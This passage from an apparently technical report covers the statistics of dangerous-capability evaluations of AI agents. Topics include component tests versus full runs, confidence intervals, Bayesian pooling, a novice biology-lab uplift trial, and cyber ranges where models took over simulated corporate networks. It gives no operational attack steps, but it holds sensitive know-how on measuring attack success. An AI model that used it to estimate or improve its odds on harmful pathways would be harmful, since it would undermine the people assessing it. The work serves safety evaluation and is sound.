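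Reduced effort doesn't seem to explain these errors, because Qwen3-8B produced more text per step on the longer chains, 195 tokens instead of 144. The models that Li and colleagues tested, by contrast, reasoned less about each problem. Both cases would give a positive residual, but asking for more effort would be an obvious remedy only in the second.

Both of Zhao's models are small, and the task involves no tools or real environment, so the size of the effect may be quite different on a dangerous pathway. The experiment still shows that a checkpoint test can be too easy even at stage one, where the state is identical and the agent has no history. The component test presents only stage one, while in a full run the agent has already been given the whole job.

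### Success rates and task length

Evaluators who can safely run only the first part of a pathway want to know whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a run goes on. Suppose half of all runs get through the first four hours of an eight-hour pathway. If the risk stays constant, a quarter of all runs will finish. More will finish if the risk falls over time, and fewer if it rises.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that the risk is roughly constant. He used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of a task by how long a person needs for it. On this model, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

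P(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. This is the product prediction for a task made of many equal steps, each with the same chance of failure and no way to recover. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80 percent success rate on tasks of about 19 minutes. METR's own estimate was 15 minutes, which is reasonably close.

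A later analysis of METR's data let the risk change over time by adding an exponent *k*:

P(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

With *k* = 1 the risk of failure is constant, and with *k* below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6. For people, the estimate was about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this result and dropped the assumption of a constant rate. The change matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the half-life. For an agent with a half-life of one hour, the constant rate gives 6 percent success on a four-hour task and 93 percent on a six-minute one. With *k* = 0.6, the figures are 20 and 84 percent.

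A curve of this kind combines different tasks, so a falling failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes safer from failure once it survives the start of a task. Ord had already warned in a footnote to the 2025 paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a falling risk. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour, half have a half-life of four hours, and the risk within every task is constant. The average success rate is 28 percent on four-hour tasks and 13 percent on eight-hour tasks, whereas a constant rate across all tasks, with the same success rate at four hours, would give 8 percent at eight. The curve flattens only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

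Zhao proves that more data of the same sort doesn't solve this problem. If tasks can differ in difficulty, any curve of the type METR fits that is compatible with a falling risk within each task is also compatible with a constant or rising one. Each task has only one length, so the curve doesn't show how the same task would have gone had it been shorter or longer.

Running each task several times helps somewhat to separate differences among tasks from changes in the risk of failure during a task. Suppose tasks of a given length have an average success rate of 50 percent. If all the tasks are equally hard, two runs of the same task both succeed 25 percent of the time. If half the tasks always succeed and half never do, both runs succeed 50 percent of the time. Zhao used this kind of agreement between runs and found no evidence in METR's data that the risk falls during a task. For some of the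 strongest models, it appeared to rise.

That result still depends on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao's own experiments with chains of sums show that this assumption can fail. If long tasks are harder from the start, the data will look as if the risk rises within each task. Evaluators can avoid this problem and observe the change in risk directly by recording, at fixed points in each full run, whether the work is still correct. A success rate for the first four hours of a pathway still cannot safely be extended to eight, because the second half has not been run.

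### Changing the battery after a diagnosis

The right fix depends on the cause of the mismatch. If the prediction left out a step, evaluators should add a component test for it. If the agent's earlier errors caused later failures, they can start later tests from a sample of the agent's own earlier work instead of an expert's solution. Other causes may call for adding realistic histories to the checkpoints, including a version of the task that states only the goal, or adding an unforeseen route to the model as a separate branch. If the budgets were unequal, evaluators should match them and measure again before changing anything else.

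When an agent fails to use an ability it has, evaluators should be more cautious about lowering the prediction, because the component tests may be right about what the agent can do. Suppose the agent in the four-stage example succeeds in only 10 percent of full runs because it stops checking its work. Multiplying later predictions by 0.4 would assume that it will keep making this mistake. An attacker who found a prompt that made the agent keep checking might then succeed 25 percent of the time. Evaluators should therefore improve the elicitation in the full run before they lower the prediction.

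Evaluators also risk adding steps until the prediction fits. In the example, one extra required step with a 40 percent success rate would lower the prediction from 25.2 to 10.1 percent, almost exactly the observed rate. Any step with that rate would produce the same fit, even if it had nothing to do with the failures. Each added step with a success rate below 100 percent lowers the product, so evaluators can always remove a positive residual by adding enough steps.

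The mistake could make later predictions too low. Suppose the real cause was inherited errors, and the next model has the same stage success rates but checks its earlier work. It would succeed in about 25 percent of full runs, but the revised battery would still predict 10 percent.

Evaluators can test a proposed missing step by completing it for the agent. If the step has a 40 percent success rate and explains the whole gap, full-run success should rise from 10 to about 25 percent. If success stays near 10 percent, the step does not belong in the explanation, however well it fits the numbers. The records should also show that the agent performed the step in its successful runs, since a step it skipped in those runs isn't required.

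Peng and colleagues recommend that evaluators agree in advance on several reasonable ways to divide the task, calculate the residual for each, and draw a firm conclusion only if all the residuals have the same sign. If one division gives a residual of 0.9 and another gives −0.2, the evaluators should report that range. After revising the battery, they need new full runs to check it, because they used the original 20 to decide what to change.

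## How few full runs can correct an estimate

In the four-stage example, the residual (the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to observed success rate) is 0.92, based on two successes in 20 full runs. With one success it would have been 1.62, and with three it would have been 0.52. Evaluators need to know how much of the gap could be luck before they correct a prediction.

### What 20 runs can establish

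A 95 percent confidence interval is calculated so that it would contain the true success rate in at least 95 percent of repeated experiments. For two successes in 20 runs, the exact interval is about 1 to 32 percent, which includes the predicted rate of 25.2 percent. A model with that true rate would succeed at most twice in 20 runs about 9 percent of the time, so the evaluators haven't established that the battery is wrong. Even if the prediction had no error of its own, the correction factor of 0.4 could be anything from 0.05 to 1.3.

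Doubling the number of runs to 40 would help a good deal. If the model succeeded four times, the observed rate would still be 10 percent, but a true rate of 25.2 percent would produce four or fewer successes only 1.5 percent of the time.

The most common error bar, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would have misled the evaluators here. It runs from −3 to 23 percent, which includes impossible values and wrongly excludes the prediction. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations and found them too narrow. Even with 100 observations, the 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The paper recommends either the Wilson interval, a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. Both run from about 3 to 30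 percent in the example. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than necessary, but the extra width is fairly harmless in a safety decision.

Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, are no better with so few runs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that with 15 pass-or-fail results, 95 percent bootstrap intervals contained the true rate only 69 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for Wilson intervals.

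Evaluators of real models often have fewer than 20 full runs. The AI Security Institute (AISI) typically makes about ten per model on its cyber ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts, which gives an exact interval of 7 to 65 percent. A newer version later succeeded in six of ten. If both versions had the same success rate, nine successes would still be split at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time. The newer version also completed a second range that the older one could not, so it probably did improve, but the results on the first range are not enough to establish that.

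### When every run fails

If no run succeeds, the usual error bar has zero width, even though the failures don't prove that success is impossible. Evaluators can instead calculate an upper bound, the highest success rate at which all *n* runs would still fail at least 5 percent of the time. This bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Full runs, all failures | 95 percent upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
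| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten failures are therefore barely compatible with the predicted 25.2 percent, and 11 are not. With more runs, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs.

Like the milestone bounds, these apply to a single attempt, so a 5 percent bound still allows a 40 percent chance of success over ten independent attempts. If even a 1 percent success rate would be unacceptable, evaluators would need about 300 consecutive failures, which is feasible on some cyber ranges but not in a laboratory study with people.

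### How much the prediction should count

The evaluators in the example have more information than 20 full runs, because they also have the component tests. Bayesian pooling combines the two by treating the component prediction as if it were a certain number of earlier full runs, *w*:

pooled estimate = (*w* × predicted rate + successes) / (*w* + full runs)

The table applies this formula to a prediction of 25.2 percent followed by two successes in 20 runs. The last column gives the typical prediction error, measured as a standard deviation, that would justify each weight.

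| Full runs the prediction counts as | Pooled estimate | 95 percent range | Typical prediction error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 2 to 27% | 25 |
| 8 | 14% | 4 to 29% | 14 |
| 40 | 20% | 11 to 31% | 7 |

The estimate nearly doubles from the first row to the last, even though the data are the same in every row. If a company adds safeguards when its best estimate exceeds 12 percent, its decision will depend on whether it judges two or eight to be the right weight.

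Engineers who use this method have no standard weight for their starting assumptions either. Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, lists three reliability studies in which those assumptions counted as much as 4, 8 and about 28 tests.

Past prediction errors offer a less arbitrary choice. If *p* is the predicted rate and *s* is the typical error of earlier predictions, the matching weight is

*w* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*s*² − 1

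Evaluators should first remove the part of *s* that comes from luck in the earlier full runs. With 20 runs at a true rate of 25 percent, luck alone produces errors of about 10 percentage points. If the observed errors are typically 17 points, the battery's own error is about 14 points, the square root of 17² − 10².

The 2024 test of the milestone method by Højmark and colleagues provides ten such errors. All ten milestone estimates were below the share of runs with the right final answer, typically by about 19 percentage points. At a predicted rate of 25 percent, a battery with that record would count as only about four full runs, and the pooled estimate in the example would be 13 percent. Because the errors are all in the same direction, though, evaluators with such a record should first raise the prediction and then set the weight from the errors that remain.

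The number of component tests also limits how much weight the prediction should get. If each of the four stage rates came from 20 trials, chance variation in those trials would make their product uncertain by about 7.5 percentage points. Even if multiplying the rates were exactly right, the prediction should then count for at most 33 full runs, so a weight of 40 would be too high.

Pooling with a single weight also adjusts too slowly when the battery has missed something big, such as an easy route around a stage. If the evaluators use a weight of 40 and then see 12 successes in 20 runs, the pooled estimate is only 37 percent. If they had allowed in advance for a one in five chance that the battery was uninformative, and treated every success rate as equally likely in that case, the estimate would be 53 percent. Twelve successes are so unlikely under the original prediction that most of the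 probability shifts to the battery being uninformative.

### Component tests and system tests in engineering

Reliability engineers have a similar problem with munitions and nuclear weapons, which they can seldom test whole. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (Wilson, Graves and colleagues, 2006) gives an example of a system that fails if any of its three components fails. The example combines 20 tests of each component with ten tests of the whole system, all recording time to failure. The combined data gave a less uncertain estimate for the system than for any single component. But adding the 60 component tests improved the system estimate less than adding 20 more system tests would have.

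This ratio depends on how reliable the components are. When they are reliable, a single system test usually exercises all of them, so it is very informative. On a difficult pathway, most full runs fail early and provide no information about later stages. In the four-stage example, 80 stage tests provide as much information as up to 33 full runs, but only if the product formula is right.

System tests can also update the estimates for components. Botts describes a simple simulation that updates a system's reliability when engineers have only new system-level results. Applied to the four-stage example, it works as follows:

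1. Draw a success rate for each stage from the range that its own tests support.
2. Multiply the four rates.
3. Simulate 20 full runs with that overall success rate.
4. Keep the draw if exactly two runs succeed, and otherwise discard it.

After many repetitions, the remaining products form the updated estimate of full-run success. With 20 trials per stage, this estimate falls from 25 percent to about 19 percent.

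Botts points out that engineers can't simply add a system failure to a component's record if they don't know which component failed. But each draw that survives the simulation includes a rate for every stage, so the surviving draws still give updated estimates for each one. Stage four falls from 50 to roughly 44 percent, while stage one falls only from 90 to 89. Most of the reduction falls on stage four because its rate was the most uncertain in proportion to its size. Yet stage-by-stage grading of the same 20 full runs showed most of the shortfall at stage three. An update from final results alone can thus improve the overall estimate while lowering the wrong stage's estimate the most.

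Using stage records avoids this mistake. Wilson and colleagues describe a method that uses whatever engineers know about which components worked in each system test, which failed, and which group must contain at least one failure. In the example, evaluators know where each run stopped. If they add the five passes in 14 attempts at stage three to the 14 passes in 20 checkpoint tests, the estimate for that stage falls from 70 to 56 percent. Combining the results this way for all four stages again gives an overall estimate of 19 percent.

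Both calculations assume that each stage has the same success rate in a full run as from a checkpoint, which is the very assumption that validation runs are meant to test. To relax it, Wilson and colleagues add a bias term, β, to the product formula. In terms of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), their formula is

odds of system success = *e*^β × odds given by the product

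If β is zero, the product is right. A negative β means the whole system does worse than the product implies. In the example, the predicted odds are 0.34 and the observed odds are 0.11, so the best estimate of β is about −1.1. The bias term adjusts the predicted success rate as a correction factor would, but it can never push the rate above 100 percent.

### Dividing a budget between component tests and full runs

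Doubt about the bias term can change which tests evaluators should buy. Wilson and colleagues show that buying only component tests is the best plan for a two-component system if the product formula certainly holds and a system test costs at least as much as testing both components once.

They then allow for bias. In their example, a system test costs 30 times as much as a component test, and the budget is enough for 2,500 component tests. The engineers start with results from two system tests, both successful, and 15 component tests, 14 of them successful. The best plan is to buy 83 system tests, the most the budget allows, and spend the remainder on ten component tests. They expect this to shrink the 90 percent interval for system reliability from 41 percentage points to about 16. The system tests are worth their price because component tests provide no information about the bias. Wilson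 and colleagues expect a more even split between the two kinds of test if the engineers already know more about the bias.

For evaluators who want to measure the residual itself, Peng and colleagues give an approximate formula for its variance:

variance of the residual ≈ Σ (1 − *q*ᵢ)/(*m*ᵢ*q*ᵢ) + (1 − *P*)/(*nP*)

Here *q*ᵢ is the success rate at stage *i*, *m*ᵢ is the number of tests of that stage, *P* is the full-run success rate, and *n* is the number of full runs. With 20 tests per stage and 20 full runs, the stage tests contribute 0.09 to the variance and the full runs contribute 0.45. The standard error is therefore 0.73, the square root of their sum, and an approximate 95 percent interval for the residual runs from −0.5 to 2.4. Unlimited stage tests would reduce the standard error only to 0.67.

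If the observed success rate stayed at 10 percent, the evaluators would need about 68 full runs before the interval excluded zero, or about 44 if they also increased the stage tests to 100 per stage. Even then, they would have only about a 50 percent chance of detecting a real gap of this size, because the observed rate could easily exceed 10 percent. They would need about 100 full runs for an 80 percent chance.

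The formula also shows how to divide a fixed budget. The number of tests of each kind should be proportional to the square root of (variance from one test / cost of one test). Suppose a full run costs as much as 30 stage tests, and the budget is enough for 1,000 stage tests. The best division is about 29 full runs and 132 stage tests:

| Test | Number | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 18 | 2% |
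| Stage 2 | 26 | 3% |
| Stage 3 | 35 | 3% |
| Stage 4 | 53 | 5% |
| Full run | 29 | 87% |

If a full run cost only as much as four stage tests, full runs would take 71 percent of the budget. As full runs become more expensive, evaluators should do fewer but spend a larger share of the budget on them. In this example, even the best split of the budget leaves a standard error of 0.60, too large to establish a residual of 0.92. Evaluators should check for this problem before they spend the money.

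The plan depends on a guess about *P*, and the formula is least reliable when success is rare. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. When stage tests and full runs share tasks, it can overstate or understate the uncertainty, though Peng and colleagues warn that it understates it. If an easy task raises both the prediction and the observed rate, some of the luck cancels in their ratio and the residual becomes more certain. If it raises several stage rates together, the prediction becomes less certain. Peng and colleagues recommend resampling whole tasks, which accounts for both effects, but with only a few tasks the intervals are likely to be too narrow.

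Evaluators can also run fewer stage tests by deciding during testing where more are needed. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch) proposes sampling each item until its estimate is precise or stable. The paper reports that this removed 57 to 97 percent of the trials in an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned trials of each. The method is more cautious with weak models, for which rare successes matter most. Money saved on easy stages could pay for more full runs.

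### Correcting many predictions at once

A statistical method called prediction-powered inference offers another way to use a few expensive results to correct many cheap predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have machine-learning predictions for a large set of cases and true measurements for a small sample. For an average, the method is

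corrected average = average prediction for all cases − average of (prediction − outcome) for the checked cases

Suppose evaluators have 200 variants of a pathway, with different targets and defences, and the component battery predicts an average success rate of 30 percent. They choose 20 variants at random and make one full run of each. The average prediction for these 20 is 28 percent, but only four runs succeed, a rate of 20 percent. The predictions are 8 percentage points too high on average, so the corrected average for all 200 variants is 22 percent.

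The correction removes the battery's average bias without any theory of what caused it. The variance of the corrected average is

variance of (prediction − outcome)/*n* + variance of predictions/*N*

where *n* is the number of checked cases and *N* the number with predictions only. When *N* is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from how much the errors differ from one case to another. If the battery were 8 points too high on every variant, a few checks would be enough.

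For a single pathway and model, the method only reproduces the success rate observed in the full runs, so the component tests add nothing. In the four-stage example, the average prediction is 25.2 percent, and the average error over the 20 full runs is 25.2 − 10 = 15.2 points. Subtracting that error from the prediction cancels the prediction out and leaves the observed rate of 10 percent. Component tests help only when evaluators have other cases with different predictions, and when those predictions track which cases succeed.

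Even with many cases, the method corrects only the average. An average of 22 percent could include one variant at 5 percent and another at 60. The evaluators must also draw the checked cases from the same population as the rest, not just from the variants with high predictions.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to robots that pick up objects. The predictions came from simulations and the outcomes from trials on a real robot. In the first experiment, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested in both settings and 700 more in simulation only, the confidence interval was about 14 percent narrower than with the real trials alone. This reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by more than a quarter. In a second experiment, with a correlation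 of 0.59, the reduction was over 20 percent. In a third, the correlation was about zero, and no amount of simulation helped.

When full runs only pass or fail, it is hard for predictions to correlate highly with outcomes. Suppose the true success rates of the 200 variants are spread evenly between 0 and 60 percent, and the battery predicts each rate perfectly. Whether a single run succeeds is still mostly luck, so the correlation between predictions and outcomes is only about 0.38. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses the square of this correlation to plan sample sizes. The square is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain, here 14 percent, so even perfect predictions would save at most about one full run in seven.

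Badithela and colleagues had the same problem with single trials. They reduced it by averaging several simulations and, in the first experiment, five real trials per object. They also gave partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp with no further progress.

*PPI++* (2023) introduced a version of the method that gives the predictions less weight when they don't track the outcomes well. With large samples, it should never do worse than using the outcomes alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proved that it can do worse with small samples, because evaluators have to estimate the weight from the same few outcomes. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.35 with ten outcomes and 0.24 with 20. A safer version, which estimates the weight on half the data and applies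 it to the other half, needs a correlation of 0.58 with ten outcomes and 0.35 with 20.

These thresholds are only a rough guide for pass-or-fail results, but they suggest that the perfect battery in the example, with its correlation of 0.38, would barely help the safer version with 20 full runs and would hurt it with ten. In a test on protein data with 20 outcomes, Mani and colleagues found that the simpler version's intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time, even though the correlation was 0.81.

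### Dependent runs and partial credit

Twenty runs provide less information than the calculations above imply if the runs tend to succeed or fail together. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the variation in an agent's results into differences between tasks and differences between repeated trials of the same task. Running more trials per task reduces only the second kind.

Suppose evaluators want to know a model's average success rate over many networks, which is 10 percent, and half of the variance in outcomes comes from some networks being easier than others. Five runs on each of four networks give a standard error of 11.6 percentage points. Fifty runs on each of the four reduce it only to 10.7, while one run on each of 20 networks gives 6.7. New networks are expensive to build, so varying an existing one may be a sensible compromise. If the evaluators care about only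 one network, they need repeated runs on it.

A mistake in the setup, like the one on AISI's hardest range, affects every run, and more runs can't average it out.

How many runs evaluators need also depends on what they want to compare. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates how many runs of each agent configuration are needed before 80 percent of the variance in average scores reflects real differences between configurations. By the standard formula, that takes four runs if half of the variance in single-run scores reflects such differences, and 36 if only a tenth does. The 80 percent target concerns how well evaluators can tell configurations apart. Four runs of each may easily separate a strong agent from a weak one and still leave both success rates very uncertain.

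Giving partial credit for the steps reached provides more information from each run. NIST, the US standards agency, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on the same 32-step network that AISI used. The model completed one of ten attempts, so the exact confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.3 to 45 percent. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, another open-weight model. The average step measures the difference between the two models better than a single success does.

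The average step reached is a poor substitute for the success rate. A model that always stopped at step 17 would have the same average as Kimi K3 but would never complete the attack. Evaluators could give partial credit and still show this difference by reporting how many runs passed each stage. They could also report the success rate separately from the scores of runs that fell short. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* separates results in a similar way in its analysis of variance, but warns that selecting runs by their outcome can bias the result.

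### Decisions to make before the first run

With so few full runs, reasonable choices about the analysis can change the estimate as much as the runs do. In the four-stage example, evaluators who chose the weight for the component prediction after seeing the results could report anything from 11 to 20 percent. Evaluators should therefore fix the prediction, its uncertainty and its weight before the first full run.

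Evaluators should also decide how to handle records with no successes. If a model fails all 20 tests of one stage, the predicted success rate for the whole pathway is zero. Evaluators can avoid this by adding half a success and half a failure to the stage's record, which gives a rate of 2.4 percent, or by adding one of each, which gives 4.5 percent. The second method makes the pathway prediction nearly twice as high as the first does. The choice also affects the residual when every full run fails. If the predicted rate is 25.2 percent and all 20 full runs fail, the residual is 2.4 with the first method and 1.7 with the second.

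Evaluators also need to fix the number of full runs, or the rule for stopping, in advance. Suppose they continue until the first success and then report one success divided by the number of runs. If the true rate is 10 percent, the first run succeeds about one time in ten, and they report 100 percent. Over many such experiments, the reported rate would average 26 percent. In the example, that average would appear to confirm almost exactly a prediction that was two and a half times the true rate.

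## Whether a full run deserves to be called ground truth

To design a full run, evaluators pick a stand-in for the real target, decide how much time and help the model gets, and choose what counts as success. A mistake in any of these choices can make the full-run success rate misleading. This report has so far assumed that only luck can make that rate wrong, and that a component-based prediction should therefore be revised when it disagrees with enough full runs.

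### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR by one of the researchers on a later study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the report of that study, tested whether beginners could use such knowledge at a laboratory bench.

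Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without safety filters. Everyone worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with goals but no instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

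Three of the five tasks formed the core workflow, a safe stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three. The risk ratio (the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's) was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The table gives the success rates in percent, along with the rates that Hong and colleagues had assumed when they planned the trial.

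| Task | Internet, assumed | Internet, observed | AI, assumed | AI, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | – | 78 | – | 82 |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 | 55 | 58 | 69 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 58.5 | 18 | 85.5 | 16 |
| Virus production (core) | 42 | 12 | 63 | 18 |
| RNA measurement (extra) | – | 7 | – | 10 |
| All three core tasks | 18.8 | 6.6 | 40.4 | 5.2 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant, though cell culture came closest. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of the AI group and 62.5 percent of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a statistically significant difference. But people who keep attending may differ from those who stop, so random assignment doesn't fully protect this comparison from bias. In molecular cloning, the AI models often gave participants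 wrong answers.

### Where the planning estimate went wrong

Hong and colleagues used a component-based prediction to decide how many people they needed. They took a success rate for each core task, assumed that success at cell culture and at virus production would tend to go together, and combined the rates to predict success on the whole workflow. The correction factor turned out to be 0.35 for the internet group and 0.13 for the AI group.

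The estimates in the table for cell culture were fairly close, but those for cloning and virus production were three to five times too high. This suggests that the error was in the estimates for individual tasks. An evaluator who saw only the last row might conclude instead that the tasks were harder to do together than separately.

Even with the right success rate for each task, multiplying the rates would have given too low a figure. People could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so the virus production rate already reflects both tasks. Multiplying it by the cloning rate gives 2.9 percent with AI and 2.2 percent without, or about four people in all, but nine completed the workflow. The estimate was probably too low because people who succeeded at cloning also tended to succeed at virus production. Dropouts add to this pattern, because Hong and colleagues counted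 the 25 people who left or missed too many sessions as non-completers.

### What so wide an interval can correct

The interval for the risk ratio is consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate to a quarter and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. In a companion study, subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Their predicted ratio of 2.25 lies inside the interval, so the trial doesn't rule out their prediction of AI's relative benefit.

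The trial can correct the forecast of the AI group's success rate. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 13 percent, so the forecast of 27 percent was at least double the true rate under the trial's conditions. The forecast of a 15-point gain was also wrong, because by a standard approximation the true difference between the groups is between a 10-point loss and a 7-point gain. The 12 percent forecast for the internet group is still compatible with the data.

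The value of the trial therefore depends on which estimate evaluators want to correct. They now have good reason to lower their estimate of how many novices in a hundred could do this work with AI. But if they want to multiply a baseline risk by the effect of AI, the interval for that effect allows answers that differ by a factor of 11. METR's post reports that several people lowered their risk estimates after the trial. That is reasonable if they had expected a quarter of novices to succeed, but the main result gives much less reason to lower an estimate of the risk ratio.

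*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much larger benefit in a computer-based study, where novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with the internet only. If evaluators had used that figure to predict the risk ratio in the laboratory trial, their prediction would have been too high, since even the top of the trial's interval is 2.62. The computer-based result could still be correct, because answering questions on a screen requires no manual skill, and a participant who gets a correct answer from an AI model may still ruin the cells. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show manual techniques.

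A more precise trial would have to be much larger. Hong and colleagues calculated that theirs had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By their planning method, a trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, and took four people more than a year. Few others have tried anything similar. *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Hong and colleagues list it among earlier laboratory studies that had ten or fewer participants, were short, or both. Such a pilot can reveal unclear instructions or broken equipment, but it can't correct a predicted success rate of a few percent.

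METR's post argues that the need for skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, because a leading biology benchmark can cost as much as a trial. It puts the cost of two such benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing another AI model with the same participants would be fairly cheap. But testing more models wouldn't narrow the interval for the first one unless evaluators also recruited more participants.

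### Checkpoints inside a full run

The trial was close to a full run, but participants never joined the tasks into a single workflow. They started virus production from what was in effect a checkpoint, using prepared materials instead of what they had made in the cloning task, so their earlier mistakes could not spoil the result. The 5.2 percent is the share of people who passed three separate tests, and it leaves out much of the added difficulty of combining the tasks, which full runs are supposed to measure.

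The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and its cloning task was simpler than real cloning. These simplifications probably made success more likely than on the real pathway. But participants had only eight weeks, and many of them used the AI models poorly. METR's post says it is still unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

Results for single tasks can improve the estimate for the whole workflow. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in participants' skill. The model gave a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core workflow, with a 95 percent range from 0.69 to 2.35. On a logarithmic scale, this range is about half as wide as the original, and the best estimate changed from slight harm to moderate benefit.

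This analysis also has weaknesses, since Hong and colleagues had not planned it in advance and it assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related. Still, the AI group did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Those steps aren't independent evidence, because the same people took them in sequence, but with them it looks less likely that AI hindered participants than it does from the four successes against five alone. An evaluator who used only the 0.79 figure because it came from the complete workflow would ignore most of the data.

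### A network that two models always solved

The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range seems to have the opposite problem, because its results look almost too clear. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. From 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95 percent confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range is above about 78 percent.

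AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can find their own way through a carefully designed company network. But the setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the externally facing machines. Here too, a full run became a run from a checkpoint, this time by accident, because the models began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold, though without login details.

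*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further differences from a real attack, besides the disabled safeguards and the absence of a security team. Automated protection was running, but the institute had switched off one important security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked recent updates, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services.

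The result would therefore validate only a narrow prediction of how often a model without safeguards can get from a foothold to control of this network when nobody is watching. If evaluators had predicted a 60 percent rate from component tests, the chance of 12 successes in a row would have been 0.2 percent, and they should raise the estimate. With a predicted rate of 90 percent, the chance would have been 28 percent, which gives little reason to change the estimate. Nobody appears to have published such a prediction before the test.

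To estimate how often the whole attack would succeed, evaluators would still need success rates for the steps that weren't tested. Suppose a model gets a foothold from outside 40 percent of the time, and in half of those cases avoids detection long enough to finish. Even if it always succeeded at the part that Zero Energy tested, only 20 percent of attacks would succeed. Detection could matter a good deal, because the median run lasted 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which gives a security team time to notice something.

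The result is better evidence of what the models can do at all. Thesis9 reports that the institute says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The institute's reason is that the models, given only a goal, did original security research and carried out a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

The weak point in the institute's conclusion is the word "hardened". A network with an accidental opening and one protection switched off is less hardened than its designers intended, and Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. Real companies also make setup errors and delay updates, which partly defends the conclusion, but this supports a claim about typical company networks more than one about the best-protected ones.

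### How full runs go wrong

Both tests used a stand-in target, and its differences from the real thing can make the task easier or harder. A small network gives an attacker less to search through, but it also has fewer weak points. The virus in the laboratory trial was simpler to build than influenza, but in the real world nobody would have to finish within 156 hours. Evaluators often assume that a stand-in is easier overall, which would make the full-run rate an upper bound, but listing more differences doesn't tell them which way to adjust the result.

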